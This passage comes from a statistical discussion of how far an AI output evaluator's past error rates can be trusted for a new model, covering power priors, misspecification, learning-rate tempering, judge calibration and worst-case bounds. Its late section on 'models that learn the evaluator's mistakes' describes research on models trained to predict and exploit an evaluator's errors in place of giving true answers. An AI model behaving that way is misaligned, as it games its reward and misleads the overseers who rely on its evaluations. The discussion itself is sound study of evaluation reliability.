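The power has more than doubled, but the false positive rate has risen tenfold. A team with no record could get the same error rates by allowing five mistakes. The record is already fixed when the audit begins, so it can only change which audit results count as a pass. For a simple count, no rule has more power than a cutoff with the same false positive rate. To bring false positives back below 5%, the team must go back to allowing two mistakes, which removes the added power.

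Kopp-Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this with a trial of 40 children in which a drug is uninteresting if no more than 20% respond. Without borrowing, the trial needs 13 responders to succeed, and the false positive rate is 4.3%. Adding an adult trial in which 12 of 40 patients responded lowers the threshold to 12 with an equally weighted mixture and raises the false positive rate to 8.8%. With the empirical-Bayes power prior, the threshold falls to 11 and the false positive rate rises to about 16%. The empirical-Bayes method pools the two trials completely whenever 9 to 16 children (22.5% to 40%) respond. Adjusting each method to control false positives returns the threshold to 13.

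They don't conclude that researchers should stop borrowing, because they think strict control is the wrong requirement for a method that uses outside evidence. They think it matters more whether that evidence deserves trust. In *Beyond the classical type I error*, Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023) propose averaging the false positive rate over a *design prior*, a distribution of true values that the researchers consider plausible. This average stays at the intended level in large samples when a trial borrows data for its control group and the design prior matches the prior used in the analysis.

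Averaging over the mixture prior makes the evaluator test look much safer. If the true specificity came from that prior, the team would wrongly accept only about 3% of the evaluators that fell short, compared with 43% when the true specificity is exactly 0.80. The chance that any given evaluator both falls short and is accepted would be about 0.5%.

But that average includes many evaluators with specificities of 0.30 or 0.50, which almost any audit would expose. If the inadequate evaluators instead have specificities spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, the team would wrongly accept about 12% of them. This range is plausible, because false acceptance in Li's coding data differed by more than 20 points between the weaker and stronger agents. Averaging over plausible cases is a sensible way to measure performance, but the team must justify its design prior separately from the prior it hopes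 to use. Otherwise, an optimistic team will judge the prior it hopes to use too favourably.

A reliable upper limit on the change would also help. Weru and colleagues compared borrowing with an ordinary test with the same maximum false positive rate, in trials with 20 patients in each group and 15 earlier controls. Borrowing added up to 9.8 percentage points of power when the old and new controls could differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations, but at most 0.8 points when they could differ by up to 0.5. A team rarely has grounds for a limit as tight as 0.1 for a new AI model.

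### Weighing the two mistakes

*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) says that regulators decide case by case how far to relax control of false positives, based mainly on their confidence in the prior. The consequences of the two possible mistakes also matter. A team that wrongly drops a good record has to pay for more labels and may delay a release, while one that wrongly keeps a bad record may release an unsafe model.

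Suppose a failed output is an unsafe one and 500 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.90 passes 50 of the unsafe outputs, and one with a specificity of 0.70 passes 150. If the evaluator's specificity has dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, an estimate based on the old rate would leave out the extra 100. When the evaluator is a safety check, relying on an outdated rate is therefore usually the more harmful mistake.

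If wrongly accepting an evaluator is R times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the team minimises its expected loss by accepting only when the probability that the evaluator's specificity is inadequate is below 1 / (1 + R). The 95% rule above corresponds to R = 19. With R = 99, the team needs 99% confidence, and under the mixture it can accept at most three mistakes in 30 instead of five. The chance of accepting an evaluator with a specificity of 0.80 then falls from 43% to 12%, and with a specificity of 0.70 from 8% to about 1%. However, an unchanged evaluator passes 65% of the time instead of 93%.

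A lower starting weight is another safeguard with little downside. If the audit matches the record, with 27 rejections in 30, reducing the weight from 0.80 to 0.50 barely changes the estimated specificity. With seven rejections in ten, the same reduction lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.76, removing about half the error if the true value is 0.70.

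## When the statistical model itself is wrong

The priors in the last section all allowed the new model's specificity to differ from the old one's. A simpler analysis assumes one specificity for every model, pools all the verdicts and updates in the usual way. If the evaluator catches a smaller share of the new model's failures, no single specificity is correct for all the models, so the statistical model is *misspecified*. Bayesian updating still produces an estimate and an interval, but neither indicates that the assumption is wrong.

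Suppose the team has records for ten earlier models, each with 200 failed outputs, and the evaluator rejected 180 of each 200. The audit of the new model adds 30 failures, of which the evaluator rejected 21. The combined total is 1,821 rejections in 2,030 failures. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(1822, 210), with a mean of 0.897 and a 95% interval of about ±0.013. If the evaluator's true specificity on the new model is 0.70, the estimate is too high by 29 posterior standard deviations.

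A longer record makes the error more confident:

| Earlier models | Old failures | Mean specificity | 95% interval | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.871 | ±0.043 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.897 | ±0.013 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.900 | ±0.004 | 0.62 |

The true accuracy is 0.50 in every row. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data generally doesn't fix misspecification.

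### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a posterior behaves as data accumulate when the model is false. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to the best-fitting parameter values, which are those that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the data and the distribution the model implies.

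For pass-or-fail verdicts, finding the least bad value is easy. If the evaluator rejects a share r of all the labelled failures, the value s that minimises the divergence is the one that maximises

r × ln(s) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − s),

which is s = r. The posterior therefore settles on the average specificity over all the labels, and this average depends on how many labels the team happened to collect for each model. With 2,000 old failures and 30 new ones, it is 0.897. With 2,000 of each, it would be 0.80, which is wrong for all eleven models.

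Berk also showed that several values can fit equally badly, in which case the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose a team considers only two possibilities, that the specificity is still 0.90 or that it has dropped to 0.70. If the true value is about 0.814, the two fit equally badly. The evidence then drifts at random, and the team will be almost sure of 0.90 at some points and almost sure of 0.70 at others, however many labels it collects. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 avoids this. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, showed that the posterior does settle for exponential models, a class that includes the binomial, under mild assumptions.

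Even when the posterior settles on a single value, its interval can have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in large samples the posterior is approximately normal and correctly centred on the least bad value. But its width comes from the assumed model, while the estimate's real variability depends on how the data arose. In their example, the model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is σ, so the Bayesian interval should be σ times as wide as it is. If σ is 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If σ is 0.5, the interval almost always contains it.

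A wrong statistical model can therefore produce an interval that is too narrow or too wide for the quantity it estimates, or it can estimate a quantity other than the one the team wants. In the ten-model example, ±0.013 is a reasonable interval for the average specificity over all the labels if the verdicts are independent. The mistake is to use that average for the new model.

### Tempering the likelihood

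A popular remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In between, the data count for less than they normally would. In the ten-model example, the tempered posterior is

Beta(1 + 1821η, 1 + 209η).

The formula resembles the power prior, but the power prior discounts only the record, while tempering discounts the record and the audit together. This makes a large difference:

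| Method | Mean specificity | 95% interval | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating, one specificity | 0.897 | ±0.013 | 0.62 |
| Everything tempered at 0.1 | 0.893 | ±0.042 | 0.62 |
| Record alone discounted to 0.1 | 0.871 | ±0.043 | 0.61 |
| Record alone discounted to 0.01 | 0.769 | ±0.113 | 0.55 |
| Audit alone | 0.688 | ±0.158 | 0.49 |

Tempering at 0.1 makes the interval about three times as wide but barely moves its centre, because the old labels still outnumber the new ones by 67 to 1. Discounting only the record changes that ratio, so the estimate moves towards the audit. The tempered interval would reach 0.70 only at a rate of roughly 0.01, at which the audit's 30 labels together would count for less than a third of one label.

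This applies beyond the example. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, cite a general result that, in large samples, a fixed rate rescales the posterior's variance but leaves its mean unchanged. The mean moves away from the usual estimate only if the rate shrinks quickly as the amount of data grows. It then moves towards the prior, which helps only if the prior is closer to the truth.

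### How ordinary updating can fail in simple regression

When a model has many parameters, tempering can do more than widen an interval. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal* using linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables. They generated outcomes that depended on only four variables, then used Bayesian updating to choose among models with up to 50 or 100 variables.

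The models assumed that the amount of random noise was the same everywhere. In the actual data, a coin toss decided whether each point was noisy or "easy", meaning that every variable and the outcome were exactly zero. Although the easy points lay on the true regression line, ordinary updating favoured models with many irrelevant variables, which predicted badly, and it overestimated how well they would predict. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise was constant, the extra variables caused no trouble.

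The correct four-variable regression was available throughout and was also the least bad model by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the result seems to contradict the theory above. The explanation is that theorems about convergence to the least bad value assume conditions that are demanding for models with many or infinitely many parameters. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, had to limit how complex the set of models could be and require enough prior probability near the best ones.

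Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by testing it on the data:

1. Choose a list of candidate rates. They used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the points so far.
3. Calculate how badly a single parameter value drawn from that posterior would predict the new point, on average over all possible draws. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the value gave to the actual outcome.
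4. Add up the penalties and choose the rate with the lowest total.

The third step distinguishes SafeBayes from ordinary Bayesian model choice, which averages the predictions before taking the logarithm. Many models that predict badly alone can predict well when averaged, so ordinary updating can keep all of them. SafeBayes scores them one at a time, which penalises a posterior that is spread over models that disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing the rate in the ordinary way, but it stayed close to 1 and didn't help.

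With SafeBayes, the regressions needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as when the model was correct. That is about as good as one could hope for, since half the points carried little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary updating. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test data "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures.

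SafeBayes wouldn't help in the ten-model example. It lowers the rate when the posterior stays spread out over conflicting explanations, but a posterior for a single specificity quickly becomes narrow. If the verdicts arrived in chronological order, SafeBayes would choose a rate at or close to 1 and leave the estimate near 0.90. A team has more reason to worry about the failure SafeBayes addresses if it analyses its evaluator with a large regression on dozens of task and output features.

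### Other ways to choose the rate

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests SafeBayes against three other rules for choosing the learning rate. Holmes and Walker's rule matches the information the team would expect to gain if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues' rule matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which estimates variability by repeatedly reweighting or resampling the data. Syring and Martin's rule uses resampling to adjust the rate until 95% intervals contain the original estimate about 95% of the time.

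The first test was the case of a wrongly assumed standard deviation. There, the ideal rate is

η = assumed variance / true variance.

All four rules worked when the assumed variance was only slightly wrong. As the assumed variance got further from the true one, the intervals from SafeBayes and from Holmes and Walker's rule contained the true value less and less often, while those from the other two rules stayed reliable. When the amount of noise in a regression depended strongly on one of its variables, only Syring and Martin's rule gave reliable intervals. The average error of the estimates was about the same under every rule, which again shows that the rate mainly affects the width of the intervals.

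In a harder test, Wu and Martin estimated the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients would notice, using a logistic regression with the wrong curve. None of the rules could correct for a badly wrong curve, and even in the mildest case, the intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. Syring and Martin's rule gave intervals with the intended 95% coverage when the threshold was estimated directly, without modelling the curve, using a penalty for each patient the threshold would misclassify.

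Their rule is slow, because it needs many posteriors for many resampled datasets, and it hasn't been proven to work in general. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) offers a formula that takes less computation and errs towards wider intervals. But no single rate can be right for every parameter. In simulations in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026), the same change of rate damaged the intervals for some parameters more than others. An evaluator's sensitivity and specificity may likewise need different rates, for example if its verdicts cluster by task for failures but not for good outputs.

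Choosing the rate by how well it predicts can also be unreliable. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the rate has almost no effect on predictions once the sample is reasonably large. In the ten-model example, the predicted chance that the evaluator rejects the next failure is 0.897 at a rate of 1 and 0.893 at 0.1, so the evaluator's verdicts would provide little evidence for choosing between the two rates. Ray and colleagues found that some forms of cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, pushed the rate towards zero as the amount of data grew. Other forms sometimes produced an infinite rate, which removes the prior's influence completely.

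Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, treat the learning rate as an unknown with its own prior. They split the data into a training part and a calibration part, and give a rate more weight if the tempered posterior from the training part predicts the calibration part well. They predict all the calibration data jointly when the goal is to estimate parameters, and score each calibration point separately when the goal is prediction. With unlimited calibration data, the rate remains uncertain in the first case but usually settles on one value in the second.

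The result depends on which data the team uses for calibration. If it splits the pooled verdicts at random, both parts contain the same mix of old and new models, so calibration can't detect the change. If it trains on the record and calibrates on the audit, the rate applies only to the record. Lee, Liu and Nicholls note that the version for estimating parameters then has the same form as the normalized power prior. A severe conflict between the record and the audit can drive the rate to zero. This split makes the method useful here because it uses the team's knowledge of where the model is likely to be wrong.

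### Allowing for small errors in the data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, set the learning rate according to how inaccurate the team expects the data to be. Ordinary updating conditions on the exact data. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions only on the data being close to what the model would have produced. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this is nearly the same as counting n verdicts as

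1 / (1/n + 1/α)

verdicts, where a smaller α allows for larger errors. The effective number of verdicts can never exceed α, so the interval never shrinks to nothing.

For example, suppose we test whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time, but small mistakes have raised the observed rate to 51%. With enough data, ordinary updating drives the probability that the true rate is 50% towards zero. The coarsened posterior, with α = 1,250 to allow for errors of about two percentage points, still favours 50%. If the observed rate is 56%, the coarsened posterior rejects 50% once there is enough data, as it should.

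For a specificity near 0.90, the same reasoning gives α ≈ 0.18 / (tolerated error)². Allowing for errors of two percentage points makes α 450. The 2,030 verdicts in the ten-model example then count as about 370, and even an unlimited record would leave an interval of ±0.028. But allowing for a drop of 20 points would make all the verdicts, including those in the audit, count as fewer than ten. Coarsening therefore suits small distortions. Using it to guard against a large change in one model would waste most of the evidence.

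Coarsening is more useful when a slightly wrong model leads to a complicated answer. Miller and Dunson generated data from two skewed groups and fitted a model that assumed symmetrical ones. As the data grew, ordinary updating kept adding groups to make up for the wrong shape, while the coarsened posterior settled on two groups. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* uses tempering for the same reason, to identify patterns of mutations when their number is unknown. A team trying to find out how many kinds of failure its evaluator misses could face this problem too.

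### Matching the repair to the fault

If the evaluator's error rate has changed for one model, that model needs its own rate. The audit alone then gives 0.69 with a wide interval, and the priors from the last section can add any information from the record that still applies. A hierarchical model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because close agreement among the ten earlier models makes the spread between models look small. In the example, the old rates are identical, and a normal approximation fits all eleven models best with a spread of zero, which means full pooling. A mixture prior describes a sudden jump better because it allows for the record not applying at all.

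Tempering is better suited to verdicts that cluster by task, as in the earlier case where the 30 audited failures were three attempts at each of ten tasks and the evaluator gave all three attempts at a task the same verdict. The share of rejections is still a fair estimate of the specificity, but the usual interval is too narrow. When every task has the same number of attempts, the variance is too small by a factor of

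1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation between verdicts on the same task.

The factor here is 3, so the right learning rate is 1/3. With a flat prior, the posterior becomes Beta(8, 4), the same as for ten independent verdicts with seven rejections, and its standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.13. A team that finds the learning rate by resampling must resample whole tasks, because resampling single verdicts would hide the clustering. If some tasks supply many more failures than others, a model with a separate rate for each task is better than a single learning rate because it can also keep a few tasks from dominating the average.

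Wrong reference labels shift the estimate itself. Suppose a share e of the outputs labelled as failures are really good, perhaps because a test demanded an exact error message. The evaluator correctly passes most of them, but each pass counts against it. If it treats these outputs like any other good ones,

measured specificity = (1 − e) × specificity + e × (1 − sensitivity).

If the true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and 10% of the failure labels are wrong, the measured specificity is 0.82. Tempering would only widen the interval around 0.82, but a team that knows the label error rate e can solve the equation to recover 0.90. If the team knows only that labelling errors are rare, coarsening is a reasonable way to allow for them.

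The equation also gives a way to test whether bad labels explain the audit. For a true specificity of 0.90 to look like 0.70, a quarter of the failure labels would have to be wrong. About seven of the nine failures that the evaluator passed would then be good outputs, so having an expert recheck those nine should show whether this happened. The team should also recheck some of the failures that the evaluator rejected, because correcting only the labels that count against the evaluator would bias the result in its favor.

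### Modelling a change whose form is known

Miller and Dunson say that if a team can easily model what went wrong, it should do that instead of coarsening. The invented evaluator caught 156 of 160 blatant failures and 24 of 40 subtle ones. If all ten earlier models had this mix, the record contains 1,600 blatant failures, of which the evaluator caught 97.5%, and 400 subtle ones, of which it caught 60%.

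Now suppose that experts sort the 30 audited failures and find 8 blatant and 22 subtle. The evaluator caught all 8 of the first kind and 13 of the second, for a total of 21. It is catching each kind about as often as before, but the new model produces far more subtle failures. The team can therefore use the record for the two catch rates and the audit mainly for the mix:

specificity = (8/30) × 0.975 + (22/30) × 0.60 = 0.70.

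The 95% interval is about ±0.07, compared with ±0.16 for the audit alone. The record now adds as much information as about 140 extra labelled failures from the new model, whereas under ordinary pooling it made the estimate worse. Tempering could not achieve this at any learning rate, because it reduces the weight of all the old verdicts without using the fact that most of them concern blatant failures.

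This model could be wrong too. Suppose the audit had found 15 failures of each kind, and the evaluator had caught all the blatant ones but only 6 of the subtle ones. The evaluator would again have caught 21 of 30, but the formula would give a specificity of about 0.78, because it would still rely mostly on the old catch rate for subtle failures. The team should compare the catch rates within each kind before using the formula, but an audit this small is only a weak check. If the evaluator still caught 60% of subtle failures, it would catch 6 or fewer out of 15 nearly one time in ten.

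## When the new model's outputs cannot be labelled

An audit needs someone who can tell good outputs from failures. This may be impossible for months if only later events will show whether an output was right, or impossible altogether if the new model's work is too advanced for the available experts. Without an audit, the team has only its record of the evaluator's past reliability, the new model's outputs, and as many of the evaluator's verdicts on them as it wants to pay for.

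### What verdicts leave open

The evaluator in the running example passes 60% of the new model's outputs. Two very different situations fit that figure:

| | Specificity still 0.90 | Specificity now 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Good outputs passed, out of 800 outputs | 450 | 360 |
| Failed outputs passed, out of 800 outputs | 30 | 120 |
| Total passes | 480 | 480 |

Running the evaluator on a million more outputs would measure the 60% pass rate more precisely, but both columns would still fit. A prior doesn't show which column is right either. Suppose the team gives the record a tenth of its weight, so that the prior on specificity is Beta(19, 3), and starts with a flat prior on accuracy. Learning the exact pass rate then moves the mean specificity only from 0.864 to about 0.856.

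Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for judges that report the probability that an answer is correct. They show that a method using only labelled data from an old task and unlabelled data from a new one can misestimate this probability by at least 25 percentage points, unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose a judge gives every new answer the same score. The data would look the same whether 75% or 25% of the answers were correct, so any single estimate would be wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two cases.

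### Ranking a new model from a judge's comparisons

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, propose a method called ANCHOR, which ranks a new model before any person has compared its answers with another model's. It gives each model a score θ that predicts people's preferences between pairs of answers:

P(people prefer model i to model j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

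where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A judge's preferences follow a modified version,

P(judge prefers model i to model j) = σ[c × (θᵢ − θⱼ) + b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ)].

Here c measures how strongly the judge responds to the differences people care about. Zhou and colleagues call this the judge's sensitivity, but it is not the share of good outputs that the judge passes. The function b is the judge's bias towards answers with measured features x, such as length or formatting.

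ANCHOR first estimates the old models' scores from human comparisons. It then uses the judge's comparisons of the same models to estimate c and b. When the judge compares the new model with old ones, the new model's score is the only unknown. A final correction reduces the effect of errors in the earlier estimates.

For example, suppose a judge prefers the new model's answers to an old model's 70% of the time, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If 0.40 of that comes from a known bias towards longer answers and c is 0.8, the difference in scores is (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.8 = 0.56. People should then prefer the new model about 64% of the time.

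The calculation assumes that c and b are the same for the new model as for the old ones. The new answers' features must also lie within the range the old answers covered, because the judge's bias is unknown outside it. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about a model affects the judge's preferences.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. They had 23,284 human comparisons of 20 models and about 188,000 comparisons by ten language-model judges. They treated each model in turn as new and held back its human comparisons to check the result. ANCHOR's scores had a typical error of 0.182, compared with 0.287 for the next best method, which pooled human and judge comparisons as if they were the same. For closely matched models, those errors correspond to about 4.5 and 7 percentage points in the predicted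 win rate. ANCHOR's ranking of the new model was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best other method.

ANCHOR's nominal 95% intervals did less well, containing the score from human votes for only 14 of the 20 models. Part of the shortfall may come from sampling error in the human scores, which the intervals don't account for. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, coverage was close to 95%, and ANCHOR was more accurate than a method that had 150 human comparisons involving the new model.

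At most one of the 20 models was stronger than all the others, so the test is weak evidence about a new model that is stronger than any before it. Such a model is the most likely to violate the assumption that the measured features account for all of the judge's bias. Li, for example, could not identify what made the stronger coding agents' failures more convincing. Zhou and colleagues also show in a simulation that a preference for long answers can change the new model's rank if length is not one of the measured features.

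Verdicts can't reveal a bias of this kind. If the judge has an extra bias d towards the new model, its log-odds against old model j, leaving out the known biases, are

c × (θ_new − θⱼ) + d = c × (θ_new + d/c − θⱼ).

The right-hand side describes an unbiased judge and a better model, and both sides fit every comparison equally well. In the example above, a hidden bias of 0.5 would mean that people preferred the new model only 48% of the time, although the judge still preferred it 70% of the time. A change in c would be easier to notice, because the judge's preferences would vary too much or too little with the strength of the opponent. The range of features is also easy to check, since checking it requires no labels.

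### Adjusting for measured differences in text

A team can reweight its old labels to resemble the new outputs instead of modelling the judge's bias. If long answers make up 20% of the old data and 60% of the new outputs, each old label on a long answer counts three times and each one on a short answer counts half. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the judge's average error on the new data under two conditions. Answers with the same description must be equally likely to be correct in both datasets, and the old data must include every kind of answer found in the new data.

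A more detailed description makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. If the description is the full text of the question and answer, it usually determines whether the answer is correct, so the first condition is fairly safe. But a new model's exact answers will hardly ever appear in the record, so the second condition fails. With a short description such as length, old and new answers overlap, but the first condition can fail because the new model's long answers may be wrong more or less often than the old model's.

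*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a compromise. The method reduces each input to features that explain the judge's errors, then reweights the old data using only those features. When the evaluated model, the way it produced responses or the topic changed, the method's intervals for judge scores came closer to their stated coverage than those of other methods. The method assumes that its features capture whatever makes the judge err on the new model, as ANCHOR does for its own features.

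Afrin and Shihab's results are less encouraging. They tested 1,176 cases in which a judge's probabilities are adjusted on one kind of task and the adjustment is then used on another. Reweighting worked when they constructed the shift themselves but failed between real tasks. They attribute the failure to the text features used to compute the weights, which came from the words in the questions. The gap in accuracy between two tasks also predicted calibration error poorly. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

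A simple adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for an adjustment carried over from the old task. The audit tested a change of task, with the same model writing the answers, so it is only indirect evidence about new models. But it suggests that a team that can get even a few labels should do so before trying anything more elaborate.

### Agreement among evaluators

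If no one can check the verdicts, a team might ask several evaluators and trust them when they agree. This works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators judge a new model with an accuracy of 0.50:

| Sensitivity and specificity of each | Their errors | How often two of them agree | Specificity of the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | Independent | 82% | 0.97 |
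| 0.90 and 0.70 | Independent | 70% | 0.78 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | Identical | 100% | 0.70 |

The evaluators that always agree give the worst majority verdict. A team that chose its panel by agreement would choose them.

Language models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Bodhwani and colleagues tried averaging four judges to reduce their main judge's 31% error rate on closely matched customer-service agents. The rate stayed the same, at 27 of 87 pairs, and they conclude that the judges got the same pairs wrong.

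The more detailed counts suggest that the mistakes overlapped only partly. They cover five scores, from three judges, a pool of judges and a model standing in for a satisfied or dissatisfied customer. Sixty pairs were misordered by at least one score, 22 by exactly one and only 4 by all five. Averaging judges' scores can therefore fail to help even when the judges make partly different mistakes. Leaving pairs with nearly equal scores unranked did cut the error to 14.8%, but it excluded more than half of the pairs.

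Agreement with people doesn't prove that an evaluator is accurate either. Two language models' ratings of customer satisfaction correlated closely with those of a panel of three people, at 0.85 and 0.83. But the panel's ratings were unrelated to success, since 57.5% of the conversations it found satisfactory had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations in the sample.

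Statistical methods can estimate evaluators' errors from their disagreements, but only with further assumptions. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and machine preferences without correct labels. It assumes that each human rater's error rates stay constant across items and that raters are more likely to report the true verdict than any particular alternative. The method can also detect a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, by showing it each pair in both orders. But if a judge wrongly favours one model's answers in both orders, that model will appear to be better.

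### Trusting an evaluator that shares one's beliefs

Labellers who can't verify an output may still have an opinion about it, and may trust an evaluator more when it agrees with them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare Bayesian models of this kind of reasoning. One of them assumes that a source is either always right or answers at random. Suppose a labeller thinks that an output has a 20% chance of being good, and is 80% sure that the evaluator is reliable. An unreliable evaluator would pass half of all outputs. If the evaluator passes this one, the labeller's probability that it is reliable falls to

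(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.62.

If the output was good but the labeller failed to recognise this, the evaluator is trusted less because of a correct judgement. The more often a new model's correct work surprises the labellers, the more often this will happen.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations to compare judging sources by one's own expectations with updating trust from known outcomes, and finds conditions in which no strategy helps. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) reports that using one's own expectations can beat a fixed guess about a source's reliability if one's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavourable conditions. Labellers are likely to face such conditions when the work is beyond their competence.

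Even a slight bias can do a lot of damage. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model people who never learn the truth and judge news sources by how well the reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. If a person's reasoning has a correlation of a with the truth and b with some irrelevant factor, the person eventually credits a source with

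apparent accuracy = true accuracy + (b / a) × source's bias,

where the source's accuracy and bias are also correlations with the truth and the irrelevant factor.

Suppose experts' impressions of very advanced proofs have a correlation of 0.2 with correctness and 0.1 with how confident the writing is. An unbiased evaluator with an accuracy of 0.8 would have a trust of 0.8. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.8 towards confident writing would have a trust of 0.5 + (0.1/0.2) × 0.8 = 0.9, so the experts would prefer the worse evaluator. The experts' bias matters more when they understand the proofs less well, because their impressions then correlate less with correctness. Gentzkow and colleagues show that collecting more reports doesn't correct the mistake, and that consulting more sources may not either.

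### Models that learn the evaluator's mistakes

A capable model might also learn to predict what its evaluator will accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility for a question-answering model that earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say whether programs are correct, with a human engineer providing the feedback. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and wrongly approves 50 that contain a subtle fault. A model that always gives the true answer earns 950 rewards, while a model that predicts the engineer's opinion can earn all 1,000. If the 50 mistakes follow a pattern rather than being random, the best strategy is to learn that pattern. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the evaluator's opinion an evaluation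 simulator, and prove that every "robustly capable" model becomes one if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training.

Perfect feedback doesn't remove the risk. If the engineer labels all 1,000 programs correctly but would miss harder faults elsewhere, both models earn the full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce the simulator.

The premises are demanding. A robustly capable model acts optimally under every possible change in its environment, which no real model does. The result about perfect feedback also assumes that training does not favour any robustly capable model over another, whereas real training may favour honest answers or simulated ones. The result shows that the simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Still, Wen and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind, in which training with flawed rewards made wrong answers more persuasive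 to people.

In the running example, a complete simulator would be easy to notice because its pass rate would be near 100%, which is impossible with the old sensitivity of 0.90. A partial simulator would be harder to notice. If the new model had learned to get an extra fifth of its failures past the evaluator, its false acceptance rate would be 0.30, but its pass rate could be an unremarkable 60%.

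### Checkable tasks and delayed outcomes

A team that cannot label the outputs it cares about may be able to label others from the same model, such as answers to mathematics problems with known solutions or responses to customer requests that should leave a database in a specific state. These outputs come from the right model, but the team must assume that the evaluator errs as often on tasks nobody can check as it does on these. That assumption is doubtful if the uncheckable tasks are harder, and a model that behaves well wherever feedback is reliable could still act as a simulator elsewhere.

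A correction tested by Bodhwani and colleagues failed to carry over. Adjusting a judge's scores for the type of simulated customer raised their rank correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the same data, but the correlation dropped to 0.68 when they tested the correction on a type of customer they had left out. Checkable tasks are therefore more useful for showing that an evaluator is unreliable than for confirming that it is reliable. If specificity has fallen to 0.70 on these tasks, the team has good reason to stop using the earlier estimate of 0.90.

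Later events can also provide labels, as when a forecast comes true or doesn't, or a fault in a program may appear in use. Teams usually see such outcomes only for outputs that the evaluator passed, since they don't use the rest, but these outcomes can still help show whether specificity has fallen. In the running example, 94% of the passes would be good if specificity were still 0.90, and 75% if it were 0.70. Following up 30 passes would typically reveal two failures in the first case and seven or eight in the second.

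If the sensitivity is still 0.90, the team can also calculate the accuracy from the outcomes. Good outputs that the evaluator passed make up 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the total, so the accuracy is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. Without that assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0.45, if all the rejected outputs are bad, to 0.85, if they are all good. The team should also wait long enough for failures to appear. If a third of the failures remain unnoticed, the share of passed outputs that are good will appear to be 83% instead of 75%.

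### Worst-case bounds

When no labels of any kind are available, the team can state a range of specificities that it considers possible and report every accuracy that the range allows. With a pass rate of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.90,

accuracy = (specificity − 0.40) / (specificity − 0.10).

Accuracy rises with specificity, so the lowest specificity gives the lowest accuracy:

| Lowest specificity considered possible | Lowest accuracy |
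|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |
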